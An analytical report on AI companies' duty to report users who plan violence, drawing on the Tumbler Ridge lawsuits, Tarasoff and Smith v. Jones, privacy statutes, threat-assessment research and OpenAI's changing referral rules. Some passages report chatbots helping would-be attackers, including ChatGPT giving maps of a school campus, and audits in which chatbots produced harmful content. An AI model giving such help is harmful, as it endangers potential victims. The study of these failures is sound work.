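*The physician's unique role in preventing violence* notes that some states have written the duty to warn into statute, some courts have refused to uphold it, and some states have never addressed it. Texas lets therapists tell the police or medical staff about a probable "imminent physical injury" but does not require them to. In *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), a patient had told his psychiatrist that he felt like killing his stepfather, and he shot his stepfather within a month of leaving hospital. The Supreme Court of Texas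 held that the psychiatrist had no duty to warn the family. The same disclosure about a named relative could well have led to liability in California.

### Imminence and permission in Canada

In Canada's leading case, a psychiatrist wanted to disclose what an accused man had said in an interview. The man, whom the courts called Jones, was awaiting trial for a sexual assault in Vancouver. In July 1997 he spent ninety minutes with "Dr. Smith", a forensic psychiatrist. Jones's lawyer had hired the psychiatrist and told Jones that the conversation was privileged. *Secrets and Lives*, a comment on the case by the law professor Renke, reports that Jones said he had deliberately chosen a prostitute as his victim, brought duct tape and rope, prepared his basement for the killing and scheduled his holiday around it. He had meant the killing as a "trial run" for others, but passers-by interrupted the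 attack.

The next day, Smith told the defence lawyer that Jones was more likely than not to act on his fantasies of kidnapping, torturing and killing women without treatment. In November, after Jones pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, Smith learned that the sentencing judge would not hear this opinion. He asked a court to declare that he could disclose it.

In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada agreed that a psychiatrist could disclose the danger posed by Jones, an accused man he had assessed for the defence. Three of them would have let him reveal only his opinion, not Jones's confession. The court required a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, a threat of death or serious bodily harm, and imminent danger. Judges may weigh these three factors differently from case to case. The court found that prostitutes in Vancouver's Downtown Eastside were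 a specific enough group.

Justice Peter Cory, writing for the majority, treated imminence as "a sense of urgency" and set no time limit. As Renke reads him, a danger several years off can qualify if it is serious and definite enough. The facts support that reading, because an attack on a woman in the Eastside was very unlikely in the week the court ruled. Jones was in custody, and twenty months had passed since the interview.

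Renke objects that Cory confused how soon the harm would come with how likely and how bad it would be. He suggests that imminence should mean that the risk exists now, which is close to how American courts read the word in waste cases. That meaning would make the result in Jones's case easier to explain. But he also points out that the majority required only "some evidence" of imminence, and a great many people facing criminal charges could present some evidence of danger.

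The judges were much less clear about whether Smith had to speak. The first judge had ordered him to disclose, seeing no circumstances that could justify silence about an imminent danger. The appeal court changed the order to a permission, mainly because it thought the procedure Smith had used did not allow a judge to impose a duty. The Supreme Court left that change in place without explaining why, and Cory said he was not setting rules for negligence suits. In a 1991 case, an Alberta court had come closer to recognizing a duty. A psychiatric patient escaped from hospital, stole a car and seriously injured another driver. According to *The Case That Has Psychiatrists Running Scared*, the court indicated that the hospital might have been liable if anyone could have identified the victim beforehand.

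*Smith v. Jones* still matters for AI companies. Lawyer-client privilege is close to the strongest confidentiality that Canadian law recognizes, yet the court let a danger that might be years away override it. A chatbot user's privacy rests on a commercial policy and a general privacy statute, so it would be odd if only a danger days away could override that.

### What the disclosure statutes permit

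Three North American privacy laws bear on disclosures of this kind. All the clauses below permit disclosure and none requires it.

| Law | Whom it mainly covers | When it permits disclosure | Is imminence required? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US health-privacy rule, 45 CFR 164.512(j) | Health care providers and insurers | They believe in good faith that disclosure is necessary to prevent or lessen "a serious and imminent threat to the health or safety of a person" or the public, and they tell someone who can help | Yes |
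| Stored Communications Act, 18 USC 2702(b)(8) | Companies that carry or store communications for the public | They believe in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury" to anyone "requires disclosure without delay" | Not expressly |
| Canada's private-sector privacy law (PIPEDA), emergency clause | Businesses | Someone needs the information because of "an emergency that threatens the life, health or security of an individual" | Not expressly |
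| PIPEDA, clause on breaches of law | Businesses | They have reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to an offence that "has been, is being or is about to be committed" | Only if the offence is still to come |

Only the health rule uses the word "imminent", and it generally does not apply to a company selling a chatbot to the public. In 2021 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed replacing "serious and imminent" with "serious and reasonably foreseeable", which would have brought the permission much closer to *Tarasoff*.

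In 2001 Congress amended the Stored Communications Act to let companies disclose messages in an emergency involving "immediate danger" of death or serious injury. A year later it removed the word "immediate" from the clause on message contents. Disclosure under that clause must still be urgent, but the harm need not be near. For example, a provider that learned in January of the plan to attack the October reunion could reasonably believe that telling the police cannot wait, because the man is about to go to sea.

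Nobody has settled how far the Act applies to conversations with a chatbot. Even if it does apply, a company may rely on its users' consent, for example through its terms of service. The Act's emergency clause covers disclosure to a "governmental entity", which it defines as an American one. In a case like Tumbler Ridge, a company wanting to send messages to the RCMP would therefore need another legal ground, or it could go through an American agency such as the FBI.

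PIPEDA's emergency clause requires a company that discloses a person's information to promptly tell that person in writing. Few police officers would want a suspected shooter to receive such a notice. The clause on breaches of law doesn't require notice, but its phrase "about to be committed" suggests that if nobody has broken the law yet, the breach must be expected fairly soon.

So neither country's law clearly required OpenAI in 2025 to wait until violence was imminent before reporting a threat. A cautious lawyer might still have recommended that threshold, because "emergency" usually implies that something is about to happen, and a company that reports only imminent threats is unlikely to fall outside these permissions. But OpenAI would have been choosing to reduce its own legal risk while leaving possible victims somewhat less protected.

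### What duty-to-warn laws did

A duty to warn could save lives, but it could also lead to deaths if patients stop confiding in therapists or therapists avoid patients who frighten them.

The main study of how duty-to-warn laws affect homicides overall, Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014), estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by 5%. Edwards compared homicide rates across American states, which adopted different kinds of these laws at different times, and controlled for lasting differences between states.

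A 5% rise in homicides is a very large effect for a law about therapy. If people who were in therapy, or would have been without the law, commit one in ten homicides, killings by that group would have to rise by half to produce a 5% rise overall. Many states adopted these laws in the 1980s and early 1990s, when homicide rates were changing sharply for other reasons, and unevenly across the country. The study is a good reason to doubt that mandatory warnings save many lives on balance, but it is weaker evidence that they raise homicides by 5%.

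There is better evidence that promises of confidentiality affect what people say. In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information*, Carol Ford and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 562 Californian teenagers to hear a recording of a doctor's visit in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or did not mention it. Of those who heard either promise, 47% said they would disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs or mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise.

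The share willing to return for another visit was 72% with a promise of complete confidentiality, 62% with a qualified promise and 53% with none. On these figures, admitting to exceptions reduces trust somewhat, but less than making no promise at all.

The experiment measured what teenagers said they would do after hearing a recording, and most of them were presumably not planning to hurt anyone. Someone who is planning an attack has more to lose from a warning, so the effect on disclosure could be larger. It could also be smaller, because some people talk about violence partly hoping that somebody will stop them.

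### Is an AI company like a therapist?

The first argument for giving chatbot companies a similar duty is that they may know more about a person than a therapist does. A therapist may see a patient for an hour a week, while a chatbot company may hold months of a person's questions about weapons, targets and earlier attacks. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI employees had also read some of the messages. If they concluded that Van Rootselaar was dangerous, as the families allege, the case would resemble those covered by even Mosk's narrow version of *Tarasoff*, in which a therapist predicts violence and then fails to warn. OpenAI would presumably reply that, as an organization, it never reached that conclusion.

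The company also has some control, since it can refuse requests or close the account, but it controls only its service and not the person using it.

The ruling on the campus police in *Tarasoff* is a serious obstacle for anyone suing on this basis. The police knew about the threat and had Poddar in physical custody, which is more control than any chatbot company has, but the court still found no special relationship. The therapists owed a duty because they had taken Poddar on as a patient. A user who wants help with a spreadsheet has no such relationship with a chatbot, though one who confides in it every night comes closer.

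Scale makes the comparison harder still, because a therapist knows every patient, while a company's employees never see most of its users' conversations. If the duty covered everything users write, the company would have to monitor all of it closely. If it covered only conversations employees had read, the company could reduce its liability by having them read less. A court could instead require reasonable monitoring, but it would have to decide how much monitoring of private conversations is reasonable, and there is no established profession of chat reviewers whose standards it could apply.

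Reviewers' lack of clinical skill is a weaker objection than it looks. They have usually never met the user and cannot ask follow-up questions, which is a real disadvantage. But psychiatrists told the Californian court that they were bad at predicting violence, and Renke wrote that they have trouble predicting it any better than lay people. The court imposed the duty on therapists anyway. A fairer objection seems to be that a therapist can also reduce the danger by treating the patient, not only by reporting it to somebody else.

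If a California court extended *Tarasoff* to AI companies, they could be worse off than therapists, because the 1985 statute protects only psychotherapists. Unless the court borrowed the statute's limits, a company would face the broader duty from 1976, including liability for dangers it should have recognized.

Those limits would probably have protected OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge attack. Van Rootselaar had reportedly named a shopping mall but attacked her family and a school, so her eventual victims could hardly be called "reasonably identifiable" in June 2025. Under Californian law, the families would have more difficulty showing that the victims were identifiable than overcoming the eight-month gap before the attack.

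A separate argument avoids the need for a special relationship. The general rule against a duty to warn protects bystanders, not people who help create the danger. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, makes this argument in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), saying that "the chatbot is helping plan murders". If a court accepted this, the case would be largely about what ChatGPT told the attacker and whether it should have refused to answer, and the failure to call the police would matter less. That may be the stronger claim if the reported conversations are authentic, but the families would still have to prove that the answers contributed to the attack.

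### The lawsuits

Survivors filed 30 suits against OpenAI on 2 September 2026, bringing the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The new plaintiffs include pupils, teachers and a principal who were at the school. They are suing in federal court in California, where OpenAI is based. They allege that the company's leaders vetoed a referral to protect its reputation, The Straits Times reports. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions do not prioritize safety.

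The suits followed a failed attempt at mediation. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called OpenAI's withdrawal from it inexcusable, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss. It argues that the cases belong in British Columbia because they depend on the province's police, mental health care, gun regulation and schools, because the witnesses and records are there, and because the province's interest "far outweighs" California's (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). This argument is reasonable for the shooting itself but weaker for the decision not to call the police, since the plaintiffs' central allegations concern what OpenAI's own staff and leaders did. Three days after news of the motions, British Columbia filed its own suit in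 federal court in California, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

OpenAI took the opposite position on location when Canadian news publishers sued it in Ontario for copyright infringement, arguing that the case belonged in an American court. Ontario's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in November, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). The positions are not strictly inconsistent, because the evidence in a copyright case may be in a different place from the evidence about a shooting. The ruling does not bind the Californian court.

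Where the cases are heard could matter a good deal to the families. Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering and have not clearly established a duty to warn like California's. Even if the cases stay in California, *Tarasoff* may not apply, because the judge could decide that British Columbia's law governs a shooting that happened there. Sending the cases to Canada would not settle whether OpenAI should have warned anyone.

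No court appears to have ruled on the motions by early December 2026.

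## How threat assessment treats timing

Professional threat assessors open a case without waiting for an attack to be imminent. They consider how close an attack might be mainly to decide how fast to move and how much to do. Their methods grew out of efforts to protect American presidents, and the research behind them describes quite well how attackers behaved beforehand. It is much less useful for predicting who will attack, and even less useful for predicting when.

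### Making a threat and posing one

In the 1990s Robert Fein, a psychologist, and Bryan Vossekuil, a Secret Service agent, studied the 83 people known to have attacked or nearly attacked prominent public figures in the United States over the previous fifty years. Their study led to the Secret Service's *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment*, a guide for state and local police. Fewer than one in ten of the 83 had sent a direct threat to the target or to the police.

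*Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995) explained to police officers that making a threat is different from posing one. A man who shouts that he will kill his boss may only be venting, while a man who buys a rifle, learns where his boss parks and says nothing poses a threat without making one. Officers who wait for a threat may miss more important facts, such as the person's interest in possible targets. Those targets can also change. Arthur Bremer, who shot a presidential candidate, and John Hinckley, who shot a president, had each considered several people first.

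Fein and colleagues began with a case from Massachusetts. In April 1993 a young man at an anti-abortion protest angrily called the killer of an abortion doctor a hero. The protest's leader thought he was unstable and told a police officer that day. Twenty months later the man, John Salvi, shot and killed two people at two clinics. He had threatened nobody at the protest, and no attack was imminent. But a single remark would have justified little more than a conversation, and many people who say such things never hurt anyone.

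To judge such a person, an investigator collects information from relatives, colleagues, records and often the person himself. The investigator first asks whether the person's behaviour fits with preparing an attack, and then whether he seems to be moving towards one or away from it. The second question includes how close he is to attacking. Signs that he may be close include breaking a court order, making a will or giving away belongings.

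### The pathway to violence

Threat assessors usually describe the movement towards an attack as a pathway to violence. In Frederick Calhoun and Stephen Weston's 2003 version, it runs from grievance through ideation, planning, preparation and breach to the attack. The best data on most of these stages come from the FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), which draws on police files on 63 people who carried out shootings in public places in the United States between 2000 and 2013.

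A grievance is a lasting sense of having suffered a wrong, real or imagined. Silver and colleagues could identify a grievance in 50 of the 63 cases. Most were personal, such as a rejection or the loss of a job, and hatred of a group or an ideology accounted for fewer than 7%. At the ideation stage, the person starts to see violence as an answer. This is mostly private, although 35 of the shooters hinted to someone else that they intended violence.

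Planning means choosing the target, the time and the way in. Only nine shooters are known to have approached or watched their targets beforehand, probably because 46 of the shooters already had a connection to the place they attacked. Preparation means getting the weapons and other equipment. Twenty-five shooters legally bought a gun for the attack, but 22 already owned one, so in about a third of cases there was no purchase to notice. A breach means getting past whatever protects the target, which at an unlocked workplace may only require walking through the door.

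People can stop at any stage, go back or skip one. The model puts the stages in order but doesn't specify how long they take. Someone may hold a grievance for ten years and then go through the remaining stages in a weekend.

### How long attackers took, and who noticed

The most quoted figure from the FBI study is that 77% of shooters planned for a week or longer. This is 26 of the 34 cases in which the researchers could determine the planning time, and they could not determine it for another 29. The true share could be anywhere from 41%, if none of those 29 planned for a week or longer, to 87%, if all of them did. It is probably somewhat below 77%, because long planning is more likely to leave traces. The researchers also excluded shootings that looked spontaneous, so the figure describes planned attacks, not all public shootings.

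Preparation was shorter. Of the 46 shooters whose preparation time was known, 21 spent a week or longer on it. A rule that kept police out until someone had begun to gather weapons would often have left the police only a few days to act.

Events outside the plan can also bring an attack forward. Of the 50 shooters with an identifiable grievance, 22 experienced a trigger, such as a romantic rejection or an adverse court ruling, usually shortly before the shooting. Silver and colleagues thought these events sped up the attack but did not determine its course. A distant danger can therefore become imminent within days because of an event that an outsider could not foresee.

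The signs themselves usually began earlier. At least one person had noticed worrying behaviour in every case, and the average shooter showed between four and five kinds of it. Classmates and partners were the most likely to notice, where the shooter had any. In 52 cases someone spoke to the shooter about it, and in 34 someone who had noticed did nothing. (The categories overlap because different people responded differently.)

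In 26 cases, or 41%, somebody reported worrying behaviour to the police, and the attack happened anyway. The study leaves out attacks that were prevented by a report, so these cases don't show that reporting is useless. But early reports clearly aren't enough unless somebody knows what to do with them. No bystander told the police about a shooter's leaked intent, perhaps for fear of overreacting.

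Studies of averted attacks have the opposite problem, because they include only plots that were not carried out. The Secret Service's National Threat Assessment Center published an analysis of 67 averted school plots in 2021. In *How Secret Service National Threat Assessment Center research helps prevent targeted violence* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026), the center's chief, Lina Alathari, says that someone had come forward with information in every averted case it studied. That is encouraging, but it is close to true by definition, since a plot that nobody reports is rarely averted. Some of the plotters might also have given up on their own. Together the two kinds of study make a good case that there is often time to intervene, but they cannot show how often a report prevents a death.

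### Warning behaviours and the TRAP-18

In 2012 the forensic psychologist Reid Meloy and three colleagues proposed eight warning behaviours, patterns that suggest a growing risk of a planned attack. The definitions in the table follow *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (Almond, Zamany and colleagues, 2026). The last column is a rough guess at what a chatbot company would see.

| Warning behaviour | What it means | Would it appear in chats? |
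| --- | --- | --- |
| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack | Often, if the person asks for help |
| Fixation | Intense preoccupation with a person or cause | Often |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, or identifying with earlier attackers | Often |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, separate from the plan, to test one's ability | Only if the person mentions it |
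| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity related to the target | Partly, since much of it may happen offline |
| Leakage | Telling a third party about the intent to be violent | The chat may itself count |
| Last resort | Desperation that seems to leave no alternative to violence | Often |
| Direct threat | Threatening the target | Rarely |

Meloy later built these eight into the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, which helps police and clinicians assess people who might commit terrorism alone. The eight are "proximal" items because they usually appear closer to an attack. The other ten are "distal" characteristics, which tend to develop over a longer time and include a personal grievance, an ideology that justifies violence, a failed career and dependence on an online community. The assessor marks each item as present, absent or unknown.

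Someone with a cluster of distal characteristics and no proximal ones needs monitoring and regular review, according to Allely and Wicks (2022), in *The Feasibility and Utility of the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18)*. Even one proximal behaviour calls for active management, which may include interviewing the person and their family, checking records and making safety plans for a school or workplace.

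The TRAP-18's "proximal" items can be present long before an attack is imminent. Brenton Tarrant murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 15 March 2019. Ilardi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *The 2019 Christchurch terror attack*, compared his known behaviour with the eight proximal items. An official inquiry had concluded that by January 2017 he intended to commit an act of terrorism. Over the next few months he emailed a New Zealand rifle club to ask whether it was still operating, and booked his flight to the country. Ilardi and colleagues classed both as pathway behaviour. Under the TRAP-18, he would therefore have warranted active management roughly two years before the attack, although he seems to have settled on the date only a couple of months ahead.

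This conclusion relies heavily on hindsight. An email to a rifle club reveals no threat unless the reader already knows that the sender wants to kill people, which Tarrant took care to hide. He prepared in New Zealand for about eighteen months without its counter-terrorism agencies noticing him.

Researchers have also tried to establish the order in which the signs appear. In the Justice Trends interview *Dr. Reid Meloy*, Meloy described a study of 125 lone terrorists, who typically thought constantly about a cause (fixation) before they began to see themselves as its soldiers (identification). Knowing this order could help an assessor notice that a case is getting worse, but not predict when an attack will come.

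### What an assessor produces

The TRAP-18 is a tool for structured professional judgment, in which a trained assessor works through a fixed list of factors and then forms an overall view. The list stops the assessor from relying on a hunch or forgetting something obvious. An actuarial tool instead adds up points and converts the total into a probability. The TRAP-18 has no cut-off score, and its developers do not want assessors to measure risk by counting items. However, Allely and Wicks point out that acting on any one proximal sign already amounts to a rudimentary score.

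A threat assessment produces a level of concern and a plan for managing the case. In the earlier example, a man decides in January to shoot people at a reunion dinner in October, and tells only his sister before going to sea. An assessor who heard from her would immediately find pathway behaviour and leakage, and would probably be very concerned even though the dinner is nine months away. The plan might be to talk to him before he sails, get the rifle out of his home, find him help with whatever happened at school, and review the case before his ship returns. The concern would fall if he sold the rifle and settled into the job. It would rise if he was fired in June and started writing to old classmates, and the assessor might then ask the police to meet the ship.

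Calling the police is one option in such a plan, but not always the best first step. Fein and colleagues warned that an interview can make some people more dangerous. Someone who is suicidal and has been stalking a former partner may conclude from an investigator's visit that time is running out. The investigator may have to protect the partner or arrange a hospital bed before the interview. The investigator can close the case when the person no longer seems to pose a threat, after considering what changes could make the person dangerous again.

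Threat assessors still treat imminent threats as special cases, and the National Threat Assessment Center offers emergency consultations for them. But imminence determines how urgently assessors respond, not whether they respond. According to Police1's *How the Secret Service investigates threats before they become attacks*, the aim of every Secret Service case is to find out whether a person has the intent and the capability to carry out violence, and to step in before the threat reaches the person under protection. A person can have both intent and capability without having set a date for an attack.

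### How well anyone can predict an attack

The newest evidence on the eight warning behaviours is mildly encouraging. Almond and colleagues surveyed 257 people in Canada and the United States who said they had threatened someone between 2015 and 2020. Pathway behaviour, energy bursts and novel aggression each roughly tripled the odds that the person went on to commit physical violence, but non-violent participants also showed a fair number of warning behaviours. The study recruited participants through a website for paid online tasks and relied on self-reports, and most of the violence was far less serious than mass murder. The analysis tested whether violence followed a threat but did not test how soon it followed.

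When a warning sign triples the odds of violence, the resulting risk depends on how common violence is to begin with. If one in ten people in a group would otherwise become violent, the chance rises to one in four. If the figure is one in 100,000, it rises to about three in 100,000, and nearly everyone with the sign will not become violent.

The TRAP-18 is widely used, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. Allely and Wicks found 17 relevant studies, six of them case studies, and all 17 applied the instrument to past events. In one of the main comparisons, published in 2019, Meloy and colleagues studied 33 attackers and 23 other people who had worried the authorities. Four of the eight proximal behaviours were more common among the attackers, while direct threats were less common. Researchers who look back at a case usually know how it ended. Investigators also search an attacker's life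 far more thoroughly than anyone else's, so they are bound to find more warning signs in it. Some of the 23 might also have attacked if nobody had intervened.

Allely and Wicks accept that predicting which individual will attack is probably impossible because such attacks are rare. Nearly half of the 63 shooters in the FBI study by Silver and colleagues had been suicidal at some point before the attack, but millions of Americans who never shoot anyone have also been suicidal. Silver and colleagues had no comparison group for most of their findings and warned readers not to use them as a checklist.

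Suicide, which kills tens of thousands of Americans a year, is the best-measured comparison. In 2017 Joseph Franklin and colleagues combined 365 studies from the previous fifty years and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance, and that predictions had not improved over that period. Someone using a typical risk factor to tell a person who later died by suicide from one who did not would be right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

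The meta-analysis mostly shows that single risk factors poorly predict outcomes over the next decade, since the average study followed people for nearly ten years and most studies tested risk factors one at a time. It found little research on prediction over the next week, so it does not support the conclusion, sometimes drawn from it, that short-term prediction is hopeless.

Clinicians have to decide whether a patient is at "imminent risk". The psychiatrist Robert Simon argued in 2006 that this category is illusory, because no known risk factor indicates that a suicide will come within days. He recommended that clinicians assess the risk thoroughly, treat whatever they can and keep reassessing, much as threat assessors do.

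Planned attacks may be somewhat easier to predict just before they happen, because an attacker has to obtain a weapon and reach the victims, and other people can see some of this. But there seems to be no body of evidence on violence comparable to the research on suicide. Reviewers applying an imminence threshold therefore have to judge timing with very little tested guidance. Acting earlier doesn't remove the difficulty, because estimates of likelihood are also poor. Threat assessors cope by starting with mild, reversible steps, such as a conversation, and doing more only as they learn more.

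### What a chatbot company lacks

A chatbot company may be able to observe the planning of an attack better than most threat assessors can. Silver and colleagues struggled to date planning because it was largely a private thought process, but people now do some of that thinking in recorded conversations with chatbots. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes a test in which researchers posed as users with an interest in violence. Eight of ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, and ChatGPT gave users interested in school violence maps of a high school campus. The chatbots failed to refuse, but the questions were also a timestamped written record of planning.

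The company knows far less about the rest of the person's life. In the FBI study, people noticed worrying behaviour in what the shooter said aloud in 60 of the 63 cases, in what he did in 54, and in his online behaviour in only ten. All of these shootings happened before 2014, so the online share is probably higher now, but investigators told Rivera and colleagues in 2026 that most alarming communication still happens in person. Some warning signs may also appear only at home. *The Secret Service Quarterly* (2025) announced a case study on the link between domestic violence and mass attacks.

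At Tumbler Ridge, a local assessor who received the June 2025 messages could have asked the police, and perhaps the hospital, what they already knew about Van Rootselaar. OpenAI's reviewers had to judge the messages with little other information. If the published accounts are right, the messages already contained pathway behaviour, which would have been enough for an assessor to open a case.

Assessors also rely on repeated contact, because they expect to correct their first judgement. A company could keep reviewing an account it leaves open, but a ban usually ends that contact. The company also has few partners near the user. Fein and colleagues expected investigators to work with prosecutors, mental health services, employers and community groups. A company in San Francisco cannot ask a school counsellor in northern British Columbia to visit someone. Beyond suggesting a helpline, it may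 have little choice but to call the police, whereas a local team would have other options too.

In this respect the company is more like a bystander than an assessor. One of the shooters the FBI studied had talked to a petrol station clerk about killing "a family". Silver and colleagues want people like that clerk to report even ambiguous remarks, so that someone with training can find out more. That is good advice for a clerk, who may hear one such remark in a career. A company with hundreds of millions of users could come across a great many every day, and could follow the same advice only if it had enough trained people to look into them.

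## Where AI companies and AI laws use imminence

Most of what AI companies do about misuse does not depend on imminence, though the Tumbler Ridge case could easily give the impression that they act only on imminent threats. They refuse requests and close accounts without asking when the harm would come. Imminence matters mainly in rules about telling the police, and even there companies differ. Most of the new AI laws deal with reports to regulators, and they rarely use the word.

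### Refusals and bans

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for "instructions, tactics, or planning that could meaningfully enable violence", according to its statement *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026). This test depends on what the answer would let someone do, regardless of when they would do it.

ChatGPT can also become more cautious because of what a user wrote earlier. OpenAI gives the model short summaries of safety-relevant context from those earlier messages, since some risks become clear only over time. On GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI found that safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The summaries work just as well when no attack is close.

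Refusals often fail, but an imminence threshold cannot be the reason. For the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit*, researchers made 420 attempts, each over several messages, to get harmful content out of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. The chatbots produced the content in full in 145 attempts (35%). Results varied considerably between products. When the researchers put the same request to all four, Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it could start, and ChatGPT fell somewhere in between.

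Bans work in a similar way. OpenAI closes accounts that break its usage policies, tries to close the same person's other accounts, and lets people appeal. Many of these bans concern activity with no set date or particular victim. Nimmo (2025) reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scammers, hackers and covert propaganda operations. No one faced imminent harm in one later case, in which OpenAI banned a cluster of Russian accounts that were promoting a self-described "expert community" in Israel, apparently to small audiences, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

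To monitor for misuse, OpenAI looks at "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. Patterns take time to appear, so this approach suits slow-building harm fairly well. OpenAI was already using it in 2025, when its rule for calling the police still required an imminent threat.

### How OpenAI's referral rule has changed

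In August 2025, two months after deciding not to report Van Rootselaar, OpenAI published a short description of that rule in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). A small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others. If the reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company "may refer it to law enforcement". So the rule allowed a referral only if the threat was imminent, and even then did not require one.

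By February 2026 OpenAI had loosened the rule. O'Leary wrote that the company had worked with mental health, behavioural and police experts "several months ago" to refine the criteria. If so, OpenAI had probably begun to rethink its threshold before the attack. But O'Leary does not mention anyone reviewing accounts banned under the old criteria, and the new threshold would not affect those cases unless someone reopened them.

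OpenAI's April 2026 statement is the fullest public version of its current rule. Automated systems flag a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. The reviewer can dismiss the case, ban the user or send the case for a more detailed investigation, which uses "structured criteria" that the statement doesn't list. OpenAI says it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm ...".

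As written, this is somewhat broader than the 2025 rule. "May refer" has become "notify", and, as in O'Leary's letter, the user doesn't have to mention a target, a means or a time. The sentence about notifying the police also drops the words "serious physical", but a case still gets the detailed investigation only if it shows signs of "potentially serious, real-world harm". The October 2026 announcement seems to have kept the imminence condition, since IT之家's *OpenAI：ChatGPT可自动终止表现出暴力执念的对话* (2026), a Chinese news summary, describes OpenAI as proactively reporting imminent threats of violence to the police.

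It is odd to require imminence but not any mention of timing, although reviewers can sometimes infer that an attack is close. For example, a user might write that he has given away his dog, said goodbye to his daughter and stopped paying rent, and that certain people will soon understand what they did to him. A reviewer could reasonably worry about the next few days even though the user has named nobody and given no date.

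Other cases are harder to fit under the rule. Suppose a user spends three weeks asking about a shopping mall's exits and the mistakes of earlier attackers, without mentioning a date, seeming hurried, or otherwise suggesting that an attack is near. If Follman is right, this is roughly what OpenAI saw in June 2025. O'Leary says the company would refer that account today.

One explanation is that reviewers now treat an unknown date as one that might be close. O'Leary's phrase is "potential risk of imminent violence", and if nobody knows the date of an attack, it could be tomorrow. This reading would make the rule much less strict, but oddly, a man who says he will attack a reunion dinner in nine months would be harder to refer than a man who describes the same plan without a date. A sensible reviewer would presumably refer both, but then the decision wouldn't depend on imminence.

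Another possibility is that "imminent" now describes the risk rather than the violence. The April statement uses both "imminent and credible risk of harm" and "risk of imminent and credible violence". American courts draw the same distinction in cases about buried waste. OpenAI may not have chosen between the two phrases deliberately.

O'Leary's assurance about the June 2025 account is also weaker evidence than it sounds. She wrote to ministers about two weeks after a massacre, when they had just summoned the company and the outcome of the case was known. A better test would be how reviewers handle a hundred similar accounts without knowing the outcomes.

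### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). O'Leary says ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. If it had 500 million, OpenAI would have referred about one in 2.5 million over those three months.

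OpenAI did not publish a figure for any earlier quarter, so it is unclear whether the looser criteria led to more referrals. The announcement also leaves out which countries the cases came from, how many involved a threat to a particular person, and how many led to an arrest. A low number could mean that the threshold is still strict, or that few users plan violence in a way that anyone can recognize.

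OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as evidence. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who allegedly talked to ChatGPT over two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

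Those dates put the start of his detention around 20 June, so this referral was not one of the 200 from the third quarter. It is still informative because the alleged planning lasted two months. OpenAI may have noticed late, which would be a failure of detection, or it may have noticed early and waited until the threat seemed close enough, which would be a failure of the threshold. The published account doesn't show which happened, if either did. The lawyer's complaint also matters, because a reviewer or a judge would read a violent message differently if the chatbot had been encouraging the man.

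The other report is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. It may well have been a good referral, but stalking is not obviously a "violent plot".

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company did not commit to particular figures. The most useful data for judging the threshold would be how many cases reviewers investigated in depth and decided not to refer, and what later happened in those cases. Readers can't tell from referral counts alone how many attacks an imminence condition misses.

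### Anthropic's two known referrals

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a looser rule on paper. Its privacy policy lets it disclose personal data when it judges this necessary to protect someone's health or safety. The policy sets no condition on how soon the harm would come, but it also doesn't commit the company to disclosing anything.

Two of its referrals became public in the autumn of 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a user who claimed on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle, and who named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and the police had not arrested him when it published its report on 4 September.

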